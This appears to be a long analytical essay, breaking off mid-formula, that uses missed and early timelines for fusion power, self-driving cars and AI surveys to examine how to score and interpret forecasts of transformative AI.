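# What repeatedly missed technology timelines reveal about forecasting transformative AI

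## What counts as a missed timeline

A technology timeline is a claim about when a technology will reach a stated milestone, such as a reactor delivering power or a car driving itself. Companies, governments and researchers publish timelines to plan investment and raise money, and many have been badly wrong, in both directions. Fusion power, self-driving cars and early artificial intelligence (AI) arrived long after the dates their builders gave, or have yet to arrive. Solar power, genome sequencing and many recent AI results came sooner than most forecasters expected.

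Forecasters now publish dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Earlier missed timelines may be evidence about those dates. If they are, they should also show whether to move the dates earlier or later, and by how much.

The word "missed" needs care because people use it for bad predictions, goals that nobody expected to meet, predictions whose conditions failed, and disagreements about what "arrived" meant.

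### Forecasts, targets and conditions

A forecast states what someone believes will happen. A target is a date that an organisation commits to or promotes, and it may differ from the date the organisation thinks most likely. For example, a project manager who privately expects to finish in September may tell both the team and investors June, because people tend to work more slowly when a deadline is loose. If the work ends in September, the project has missed its target by three months, but the manager's forecast was right. Outsiders usually hear only the target. A long list of missed targets is therefore good evidence that announced dates tend to be too early, but weaker evidence that the people announcing them misjudged their own work.

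A conditional forecast can be judged only if its condition is met. If someone predicts "a working plant within twenty years, if the government triples the budget" and the budget stays flat, nobody can mark the forecast right or wrong. Forecasters can fairly use an unmet condition to excuse a missed date only if they stated the condition beforehand. Even then, readers can't tell when to expect the plant unless they also know how likely the budget is to triple.

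Current AI forecasts carry conditions too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". (By that name they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.)

Other conditions are more easily left out of headlines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the spring 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,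 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Respondents then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in 2057 or 2058 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Combining the medians of two questions this way is rough, but it shows that a reader who reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" has left out the condition and given a date seven or eight years too early.

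### Medians and scores

The panel's three dates are points on a probability distribution, which spreads a forecaster's belief over all possible dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who says "around 2050" might be astonished if the event happened in 2060, or unsurprised if it happened in 2090.

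Forecasters can also give a probability without a central date. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. If 2036 arrived without it, someone who had said exactly 10% would not have missed a timeline, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance.

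A median date that passes without the event is not in itself an error, because the event should come after a well-judged median half the time. An event that lands far out in the tail of a forecaster's own distribution does count against them. If they gave a 90% chance by 2020 and the event came in 2035, they had left only a 10% chance for any date after 2020. A good forecaster can miss like this once, but a run of such misses is hard to put down to luck.

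Telling bad luck from bad judgement therefore requires scoring many forecasts together. A first test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives median dates for twenty events, about ten should happen before their medians and ten after. Seventeen or more would come after their medians by chance in about one of every 780 such sets. This calculation assumes that the twenty forecasts are independent, which technology forecasts seldom are. If all twenty relied on cheap electricity, they will fail together if electricity stays expensive, and should then be counted as closer to one miss than to seventeen.

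Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. On a set of questions where half the events happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. Scoring rules deal with this by rewarding confidence when it turns out right. The Brier score, one of the most common, takes the gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all *N* forecasts:

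Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to score because many of them have not come due. If a batch of forecasts made in 2020 has medians in 2040, and we look only at the events that have happened by 2026, every one will be early. The opposite problem arises in a field full of promises for 2010, where leaving out whatever nobody has yet delivered removes the worst delays from the record. The remedy is to fix a scoring date and check what probability each forecast in the batch gave to the event happening by then.

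### Demonstration, product, adoption

This scoring works only if people agree on the event being forecast, and public statements about new technology tend to conflate three milestones. A first demonstration happens when a machine performs a task once, under conditions its builders chose. A dependable product performs the task day after day for customers with no engineer at hand. Wide adoption means that a large share of the people who could use the product do use it, which depends on price, regulation and how fast the old equipment wears out.

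These milestones can be decades apart, as an invented example shows. In 1980 an engineer says, "We will have window-cleaning robots by 1990." In 1989 a university laboratory films a robot cleaning one pane. In 2004 a firm sells the first model that owners can leave alone for a year, and in 2021 half of all households have one. The engineer was right about the demonstration, but fourteen years too early for the product and thirty-one years too early for adoption. "We will have" could refer to any of the three, so admirers can cite the prediction as a success and critics can cite it as a failure.

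### The slip ratio

Misses can be compared across technologies using the slip ratio, which is the time a milestone took divided by the time forecast for it. A ratio above 1 means the milestone came late, and a ratio below 1 means it came early. The engineer's ten-year forecast has a slip ratio of 0.9 for the demonstration, 2.4 for the product and 4.1 for adoption.

AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 speech, written with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the speech. Forty years divided by the predicted ten gives a slip ratio of 4.

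Even this clear case involves some choices. Deep Blue never held the title of world champion, though Simon's proviso about the rules arguably covers that. "Within ten years" also sets a latest date, so Simon's median, had he given one, would presumably have been shorter and the ratio larger.

The ratio puts long and short forecasts on one scale but hides the length of the delay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggested that a good rule over the previous 18 months would have been to expect what AI company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18. That is a slip ratio of 1 to 3, and the top of the range means a delay of one year. Simon's ratio of 4 meant a delay of thirty years. A milestone that is still outstanding has only a minimum ratio, which grows as time passes. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 2000 and still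 unmet in 2026 has a ratio of at least 2.6. Because forecasters revise their dates, the elapsed time has to be counted from the forecast being tested, not from a later revision.

### Transformative AI and high-level machine intelligence

Karnofsky's 2016 essay gives two definitions of transformative AI. The first is the rough one: AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is more detailed, and any one of three things would satisfy it:

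- AI able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

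Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. They also refer to different milestones. The first is met only once the world has changed, which puts it near wide adoption. The clause about jobs and wages requires only that AI be able to do the work, so it could be met years before the economy visibly changes.

Defining transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution has caused trouble. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who met the foundation's definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change would be "comparable to the industrial revolution". This is a weakness for scoring forecasts, because the Industrial Revolution unfolded over decades, and a slip ratio can't be calculated to the nearest year for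 a milestone that takes that long to pass.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its meaning has shifted. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked about a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". The current definition is far more demanding. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and added: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

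AI could meet the older standard, "most professions, as well as a typical human", long before it meets the newer one, "every task, better and more cheaply", but the two are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes results that Grace and colleagues obtained with the newer wording as if they had used the older one.

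HLMI is in most respects a stricter standard than transformative AI, because a system could be transformative by excelling in a few important fields. But HLMI concerns only what machines could do, so it could in principle arrive before AI had transformed anything.

### All tasks, all occupations

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The same group, AI Impacts, has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which supersedes the 2023 forecast dates. The 2023 survey remains useful as an accidental experiment in how question wording affects answers.

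Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways, each to a different random group. They asked 1,714 people about HLMI, which covers all tasks, and 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve crosses 50%.

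| Survey year | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation is most naturally understood as a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in 2023, respondents predicted that it would come about seventy years after HLMI.

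Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite explicit instructions not to. In that last case, specialists would have confused the milestones too.

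A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues could not tell which was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The dates also depend on how the answers are processed, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that readers should treat the answers as rough estimates.

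Suppose that machines first become able to do every task, and so every occupation, in 2060, 37 years after the survey. The HLMI forecast was for 24 years, so its slip ratio would be about 1.5. The forecast for all occupations was for 93 years, so its slip ratio would be about 0.4. A historian could use the first forecast to show that researchers in 2023 were over-optimistic, or the second to show that they had badly underestimated AI.

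## Fusion power and forecasts that depend on funding

The US government has paid for fusion research since 1951, and no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Many fusion researchers say the forecasts were missed because they assumed funding that governments never provided. Fusion is therefore a good case for testing how far an unmet condition excuses a missed forecast.

### Energy gain and electricity

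A fusion plant has to heat hydrogen into a plasma, an electrically charged gas, at around 100 million degrees and hold it together long enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. It then has to turn that energy into more electricity than the whole plant consumes, day after day. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse together most easily. The most common machine is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel that confines the plasma with magnets. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a fuel pellet.

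Announcements of "net energy" usually refer to the fuel gain, Q, which is the energy fusion releases divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q above 1 still falls far short of net electricity, because the lasers or magnets draw far more power than reaches the fuel, and a plant loses more energy when it turns heat into electricity. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated 2026), John Holdren, a physicist and President Obama's former science adviser, calculates the shortfall. In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, got 8.6 megajoules out of a fuel pellet, about four times the laser energy that went in. Converted to electricity, that would have been perhaps 5 megajoules, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, fell short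 of breaking even on electricity by a factor of about 70 in its best run, in 2023.

### The 1976 plan and its five Logics

The best-known fusion timeline is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran federal fusion research. The physicist Stephen Dean chaired ERDA's planning committee. The planners knew that others would decide the funding, so they wrote five plans, called Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the start-up of a demonstration reactor.

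| Logic | Funding pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | None given |
| II | Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic III was the reference case. In their summary, the planners gave a cost of roughly $15 billion (about $75 billion in 2026 money) and a range of dates from 1993 to 2005. That range leaves out both the crash programme and the possibility that fusion power would never arrive.

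A slower programme would have cost less in any one year, but not less overall. Logic II costs more in total than Logic IV because the laboratories' running costs continue for more years. In 1979 the Department of Energy, which had taken over from ERDA, estimated that a demonstration plant would cost about $12 billion in 1981 dollars whether it opened in 1995 or 2000. The faster schedule needed over $1 billion in some years, while the slower one peaked at $700 million. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, thought it likely that these annual sums were the main reason officials held back.

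The plan's dates depended on experimental results as well as funding. With Logic III funding, the planners expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if the experiments went very well and in 2005 if they went badly, because poor results would force them to build an extra experimental machine first. That ten-year difference is almost as large as the whole published range.

### The money that did not come

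The administration immediately chose a slower pace, and told Congress in 1976 that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The responsible congressional committee called the slippage "unacceptable" and added funds. In 1980 Congress wrote the faster schedule into law with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set targets of 1990 for an engineering device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recalled the plan as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. President Carter signed the act in October 1980, just as the energy crisis was ending, and Congress never appropriated the money.

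For 1990, Logic III required $746 million in 1978 dollars, and even the slow Logic II required $613 million. The actual budget that year was $318 million. Consumer prices had doubled since 1978, so this was worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars, a little over a fifth of what Logic III required and about a quarter of what Logic II required.

In 1990 an advisory committee set a new target of a demonstration plant in 2025, provided the budget rose to $620 million by 1996. Dean recounts that Congress instead cut the budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996, and that the programme gave up its target date. The largest American tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), closed in 1997 without a successor.

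The 1976 reference forecast allowed 22 years for a demonstration reactor. Fifty years have now passed without one, so the slip ratio is at least 2.3. The ratio fairly measures how wrong a reader would have been to treat 1998 as a prediction. We can't infer from it that the planners misjudged the engineering, because funding fell far below the level in every Logic that had a date attached.

### Always thirty years away

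As the date receded, people began to joke that fusion is always thirty years away. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) checked the joke against the literature. They searched for phrases such as "years away" and recorded the estimates in 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They separated estimates for the first demonstration plant from those for the first commercial plant, used the midpoint of any range, and fitted a curve to each set. Estimates for commercial plants peaked in 2001 at 53 years away, and those for demonstration plants peaked in 2006 at 29.2 years away.

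Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being decades away is "proven wrong, technically speaking", since the estimated time to a demonstration plant fell from 28.3 years to 17.8 over two decades. But the date is what matters for a timeline, so the table below adds each estimate to the year it applies to.

| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
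| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

If the expected date for fusion had not changed after 2002, fusion would have been 8.3 years away by 2022. Instead, the date slipped by nine and a half years over that period, or about half a year per year. More encouragingly, all of that slippage came before 2012, and the expected date then stayed the same for a decade. Over the full thirty years, though, the date moved back by more than 28 years, so the joke that fusion never gets any closer was about right for most of that time.

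The data are weak. About a dozen of the 45 entries are repetitions of the joke that fusion is always decades away, which Takeda and colleagues scored as the view of whoever repeated it. They recorded a book that set out "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as a forecast of 50 years. Most of the jokes are in the commercial set, so the demonstration figures are less affected, but their decline comes from fitting a parabola, which has to fall as steeply as it rose. Straight lines fitted to the same data show no statistically significant trend. If extended, the parabola reaches zero years away in 2031, nine years before the arrival date implied by its value for 2022.

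Shutaro Takeda, the lead author, also has a stake in the answer because he co-founded the fusion company Kyoto Fusioneering in 2019 and became its chief strategist. Anyone can recompute the figures from the published table, so this conflict of interest matters mainly for the paper's conclusion that progress towards fusion "is accelerating".

### Was fusion late because nobody paid for it?

The funding defence needs all of the following to be true:

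- Forecasters stated the funding condition in advance.
- The money did not arrive.
- If it had arrived, engineers would have built the machines on schedule and the machines would have worked.
- Governments withheld the money for reasons that had nothing to do with slow progress.

The record clearly supports the claims that the 1976 plan was conditional on funding and that the money did not come. These claims fit other fusion forecasts less well. In 1974, when budgets were rising fast, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a demonstration reactor would come in the late 1990s, later than its earlier forecast of the mid-1990s. Rowberg reports that Congress responded by authorising more money.

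It is harder to tell whether more money would have produced working machines on time, because nobody can repeat the 1980s with a bigger budget. Dean believed that if the US had built the compact tokamak proposed for the early 1990s, magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition (the point at which the plasma heats itself) by 2004. The best available test is to look at the fusion machines that governments did fund.

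Congress expected TFTR to give the first major demonstration of breakeven, meaning a Q of 1, but in the 1990s it reached about a quarter of that. JET took five years to build, as planned, but it also never reached breakeven.

NIF was better funded because the nuclear weapons programme paid for it. When Dean wrote in 2004, the laboratory was aiming for ignition around 2010. It later committed to the end of September 2012, but missed both dates. Simulations had predicted that the pellets would ignite, but real pellets compressed unevenly, and material from their shells mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Ignition came on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Counting from 2004, a six-year target took 18 years, a slip ratio of 3.

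ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, should reach a Q of 10 but will generate no electricity. When its seven members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. The 2010 schedule moved this to 2019, with deuterium-tritium operation in 2027. The 2016 schedule moved the two dates to 2025 and 2035, and the schedule announced in 2024 moved them to 2034 and 2039. The members kept paying throughout, apart from a deep American cut in 2008, while the estimated cost rose from about €5 billion to over €20 billion. Parts arrived late from factories on three continents, and some of the largest did not fit together or had cracked cooling pipes. If the current schedule holds, the slip ratio will be 2.8 for first operation, counted from 2006, and 1.7 for deuterium-tritium operation, counted from 2010. The first ratio somewhat overstates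 the delay, because the machine that starts in 2034 should be more complete than the one planned for 2016.

If Congress had fully funded Logic III and the programme had then slipped by a factor between 1.7 and 3, its 22 years would have become 37 to 66, and the demonstration reactor would have arrived between 2013 and 2042. This is only a rough guide, since it rests on two projects, NIF and ITER, that became well known partly because they were late. Still, it suggests that full funding would have brought fusion much sooner, though not by the forecast date of 1998.

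Governments cut fusion budgets partly for reasons unrelated to the research. Energy prices fell in the 1980s, and Congress wanted to spend less. But Rowberg found that Congress also seems to have become less supportive of the programme when members realised that a commercial plant was still several decades away. In 1984 the Department of Energy was talking of 40 to 50 years. As the expected date moved back, Congress became less willing to fund the programme, and the lower budgets pushed the date back further.

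The funding condition was also unlikely from the start to be met. Logic III needed two decades of high spending, through at least five presidential terms, on a program that would produce no electricity for sale until the end.

### One machine at a time

Fusion is slow to develop because its designers can't test the most important things on a small scale. Turbulence carries heat out of a plasma at a rate that depends on the machine's size and the strength of its magnets, in ways researchers still can't fully calculate. To find out how a bigger plasma behaves, they have to build a bigger machine. ERDA's planners listed 21 problems to solve before a demonstration reactor, and the first was how plasmas change with size, current, density and temperature.

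Under the Logic III schedule, planners wanted to follow TFTR with an ignition test reactor built from 1979 to 1985, an experimental power reactor from 1985 to 1991, and the demonstration reactor from 1991 to 1998. Work on each machine was to start in the year its predecessor was finished. That left almost no time to run a machine and learn from it before committing to the next, and one bad surprise could require an extra machine. After a bad result, a software team can often try again the same day, while a tokamak team may have to wait ten years.

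NIF is a partial exception, since its researchers could change the pellets and the laser pulses without rebuilding the laser. That helps explain how they reached ignition in the same building, though ten years late. A laser power plant would be a different machine, however. In his Belfer Center explainer, Holdren says that NIF fires two shots on a good day, while a plant would need about ten per second. He adds that the pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last looked, and that a plant could afford to pay only a few cents for each one.

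Other problems only appear once fusion works. Neutrons carry off 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion. They weaken most structural materials and make steel radioactive, so a plant might have to replace its inner parts often. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so a plant would have to breed its own by exposing lithium to the neutrons. The 1976 plan included a reactor, due in 1988, for testing materials and components under these conditions, but the US never built it. Fifty years after the plan, the companies in the Fusion Industry Association's annual survey still named neutron-resistant materials, power efficiency and tritium supply as their main longer-term problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

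### Private fusion dates in late 2026

Much of the money now comes from investors. The 56 companies in the survey raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the highest annual total in the six years the association has kept count. They raised $14.24 billion over those six years.

Helion, whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, has the earliest date. Its website used to predict that its first power plant, Orion, would start producing electricity by 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company now promises only to "begin initial operations in 2028", a phrase it does not define. A Helion executive said in the summer that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion had also said that its prototype, Polaris, could show net electricity as soon as 2024. Its goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires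 only that some fusion energy become electricity. Making a milestone easier while keeping its year is still a slip, but anyone who tracks only the announced year will miss it.

In papers published in 2026, two plasma physicists expressed doubt that Helion's approach can work. One of them, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion replies that its design recovers energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

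Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a spin-out from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is trying to shorten the cycle of building and testing. Its stronger superconducting magnets should allow a mid-sized tokamak called SPARC to reach a Q above 10, though SPARC will not produce electricity either. The American Physical Society's *A Faster Cheaper Path to Fusion Energy* reported that the goal in 2018 was to have SPARC running by 2025. MIT later gave 2026 for the first plasma, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) gave 2027. Fusion Energy Base reported that by July the chief executive put SPARC at roughly 80% built, with construction due to finish in early to mid 2027. The seven-year target has become at least nine years, a slip ratio of about 1.3, which is small for fusion. The company has already made and tested 13 of the 18 main magnets, which outside physicists had considered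 the riskiest part. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) quotes the company's head of plasma physics as saying that a Q above 1 "is not an extremely difficult milestone" for a machine designed to reach 10.

The target date for ARC, the power plant meant to follow SPARC, has not moved. In 2018 the aim was a working pilot plant within 15 years, or by 2033, according to MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that ARC is still due to deliver power in the early 2030s. The original schedule left eight years between the start of SPARC and the start of the plant, and the current one leaves six at most. ERDA's planners allowed seven years just to build their demonstration reactor. CFS has begun work on ARC without waiting for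 SPARC's results, which saves time if SPARC performs as designed but could cost a great deal if it doesn't.

In the 2026 survey, 71% of fusion companies expected a fusion plant to deliver electricity to the grid "by the 2030s". Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) presents this as growing confidence, since the figure in 2021 was just over two-thirds. But World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* noted that in the 2025 survey 84% expected grid power before the end of the 2030s. If the questions were comparable, confidence fell by 13 points during a year of record investment. The companies also need investors, so their answers are closer to targets than to forecasts. Holdren, who has no company to fund, would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, though he says he has not followed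 the field closely since 2017.

Private fusion companies' target dates also depend on funding, which the companies again named as their main short-term problem in 2026. The amounts they said they needed in 2025 totaled $77 billion, about eight times what the industry had raised by then. Some of the companies will fail before they can spend their share, but the total is close to what the 1976 plan would cost in today's money.

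## Self-driving cars and the step from demonstration to dependable service

Developers of self-driving cars missed nearly every date they gave, and unlike fusion researchers, they could not blame a shortage of money. They had rich backers, including Google and General Motors, and could often test a software change within days. By about 2014 a car could drive itself around a Californian town without a mistake, but ten more years passed before anyone in San Francisco could hail one like a taxi.

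### Three races and the promises that followed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best entrant covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in November 2007 six finished 60 miles of mock city streets with other traffic. Chris Urmson, who raced for Carnegie Mellon University, said in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the main lesson was that it could be done.

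Going from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months made self-driving on ordinary roads seem close. Dmitri Dolgov, now co-chief executive of Waymo, told the investment firm a16z that about a dozen people from the races came together at Google in 2009 to take the next step. Their project became Waymo, a sister company of Google, in 2016.

According to Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson wanted his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence when the boy became old enough to get one, four and a half years later in January 2020. This was a goal, and Urmson may privately have expected a later date.

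Carmakers were more definite. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel in a ride-hailing service in 2021. Instead, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their driving software, in 2022. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

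The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives were making in 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, none of the eighteen came true on time, and none has come true since. Brooks doesn't count a car as driverless if it can call a remote human for help, and a more lenient judge might say that a few of the eighteen came true late. The errors also weren't independent, since the executives were competing with one another and mostly assumed that a car that drove well in tests was nearly ready to sell.

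### The sceptic's own dates

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 because of what he later called "an immense amount of hype" (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He has scored them every January since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Event | Brooks's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up point | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024, with remote help |
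| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | About 14 cities by September 2026 |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together | Not before 2024 | No plans anywhere as of January 2024 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025 |

Brooks judges that his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. His clearest error in that direction was the electric car forecast, which enthusiasts called pessimistic in 2018. He now expects sales to fall short of even 12% in 2027.

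He was far too pessimistic about the taxis. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out until 2032, but objects that it still relies on human help. In January 2026 he wrote that the cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. California's regulator has since published figures that suggest they need less. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. The two figures may not count the same things, since a car might also request advice without stopping. Still, a worker who steps in once every 200 miles is not driving the car. Needing these workers affects the cost of the service, but passengers in San Francisco have been able to buy driverless rides since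 2024.

The scorecard also has a weakness as a test of forecasting, because only an early arrival can prove a "not before" date wrong. Someone who had written "not before 2100" for all four events in the table would have done just as well as Brooks so far, while telling readers nothing about when to expect them.

Brooks's 2028 date for fifty cities will probably hold. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten during the year. Waymo had passed ten by September, when Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* and Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Waymo and its rivals would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

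### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that a friend at Waymo had given him a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy concluded that the technology was very close.

Karpathy now explains the delay as a "march of nines". A car that completes 90% of its drives without trouble has one nine of reliability, a car that completes 99% has two, and a car that completes 99.9% has three. He claims that each nine takes about as much work as the last. That makes a demonstration misleading, because a car at 90% seems to have only a tenth of the work left when it may need five or six more nines.

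The work doesn't shrink as reliability improves, because the remaining failures are harder to find and have less in common. At 90% reliability, 100 test drives produce ten failures, and a few common faults probably explain most of them. At 99.99%, engineers need 100,000 drives to collect ten failures, and each may have a different cause. Brooks saw one such case outside his house in November 2025. On a steep, narrow street, a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, where a person would have seen the problem and turned around. Each time, Brooks stood in its way because he feared it would hit the delivery driver.

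By a rough calculation, a self-driving taxi needs between five and six nines to match human drivers on injuries. American road crashes caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Together, those figures give about one injury for every 300,000 rides. Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. At that pace, a car that started with one nine would need another seven to eleven years to match human drivers, and Waymo took ten years from Karpathy's perfect ride to its San Francisco service. The match is partly luck, because most failed rides would hurt nobody and Karpathy had no exact figures. But it suggests that someone who knew the injury rate in 2014, and had a realistic idea of the work behind each nine, could have come close to the right date.

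Counting failures per mile also assumes that failures happen one at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Each car behaved as designed, and testing any one car alone would not have exposed the problem.

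### How many miles prove a car safe?

Even a company whose cars are safe enough has trouble showing it, because people rarely die in car crashes relative to how far they drive. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence required, the number of miles is:

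*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

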